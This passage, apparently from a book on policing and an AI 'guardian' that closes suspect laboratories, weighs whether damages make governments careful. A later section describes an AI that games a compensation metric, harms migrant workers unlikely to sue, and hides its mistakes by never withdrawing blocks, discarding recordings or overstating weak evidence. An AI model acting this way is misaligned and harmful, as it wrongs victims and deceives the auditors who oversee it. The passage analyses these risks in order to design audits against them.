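In *Making Government Pay* (2000), the legal scholar Daryl Levinson gives a reason to doubt that having to pay damages makes a government more careful. A company that has to pay damages loses profit, so it will take any precaution that costs less than the damages. A government doesn't seek profit, and its politicians care about political support. Taxpayers fund the damages, so politicians have reason to care about the cost only if voters notice and object. Compensation might even make a harmful policy easier to continue, because it goes to the people who would otherwise have been the policy's angriest opponents.

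If Levinson is right, several earlier calculations are too optimistic. They assumed that having to pay for mistaken closures would keep an operating body from going below the one-in-2,500 threshold. But the body's directors would not pay the $400,000 themselves. They would probably lose their jobs if they missed a plague and might hear nothing about a few hundred extra closures, so they would have good reason to be too cautious at other people's expense.

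American policing provides evidence for this view. Joanna Schwartz's *Police Indemnification* (2014) found that officers personally paid about 0.02 percent of the money that victims won in civil rights cases, while their governments paid nearly all the rest. If Lipps wins, the detective will probably not pay much of the award either. But large bills sometimes change behaviour. John Rappaport's *How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police* (2017) describes how insurers have pushed American police departments to improve their training and policies. A small town that loses its insurance may have to close its police department. The operating body would face much less of this pressure, because the whole world's taxpayers would cover its bills.

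Taking 10 percent of each award from the body's own budget would help a little, because managers tend to notice when they have less money for staff. Personal consequences for directors would probably help more. The treaty could require the body to publish the number of mistaken blocks in each country every month, so that governments would have to explain them to voters. It could also require directors to leave their posts if more than 3 percent of blocks turned out to be mistaken, unless the member states voted to keep them. This might tempt directors to hide mistakes, so someone else would have to count them.

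Levinson's argument is about whether payment prevents harm, so it does not weaken the fairness argument for compensating the laboratory's owner.

### An AI that learns to avoid paying

A guardian might respond to costs far more consistently than a government does. Its designers could train it to keep compensation low, hoping it would make fewer mistakes, but an AI trained to improve a number may do so in a way they didn't intend. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an AI to score points in a boat-racing game, expecting it to learn to finish the race. Instead, it circled in a lagoon and hit the same targets again and again, while its boat crashed and caught fire.

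A guardian that counted only the compensation people received would count unclaimed losses as zero. If only one laboratory owner in ten claimed, the average closure would cost $40,000 in compensation instead of $400,000, and the guardian's threshold for closing a laboratory would fall to one in 25,000. The guardian would also learn to prefer victims who seldom claim. If it could stop a suspicious shipment by either closing a large company's warehouse or freezing the accounts of fifty migrant workers, it might freeze the accounts because the workers would be less likely to hire a lawyer.

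The AI could also reduce the compensation bill by making its mistakes harder to discover. It might never withdraw a block, fail to save the recording that showed what was in the freezers, or describe weak evidence as strong. It could learn to do these things because they kept the bill down, without disliking people or wanting money.

The opposite danger is a guardian that blocks too little. An AI that lost points for compensation but not for missed attacks would do best by never blocking anyone. An AI that lost points for both could still block too little if its designers set the value of preventing an attack too low. If they set it at $100 million when the true figure was $1 billion, the AI would wait until the chance of an attack reached one in 250, ten times the correct threshold, and would ignore some laboratories it should have blocked.

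The safest approach is to keep compensation out of the guardian's training. The guardian still needs some measure of the harm that a mistaken block does, or it would close every building that looked slightly suspicious. People should base that measure on what victims lose, including those who never claim. After each confirmed mistake, engineers could also teach the guardian the distinction it missed, such as how a vaccine laboratory's purchases differ from a weapons maker's, without giving it any reason to keep claims down.

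Outside auditors could estimate how often the guardian was wrong by investigating a random sample of its blocks. If they examined 10,000 and found 200 mistakes, the true error rate would probably be between 1.7 and 2.3 percent, no matter how few people had filed claims. Auditors could check a sealed building by looking inside, but when the guardian had stopped someone over a purchase, they would sometimes have to record that nobody could tell whether it was wrong. They would also need their own inspectors, because a guardian that had learned to hide its mistakes could mislead anyone who relied on its cameras.
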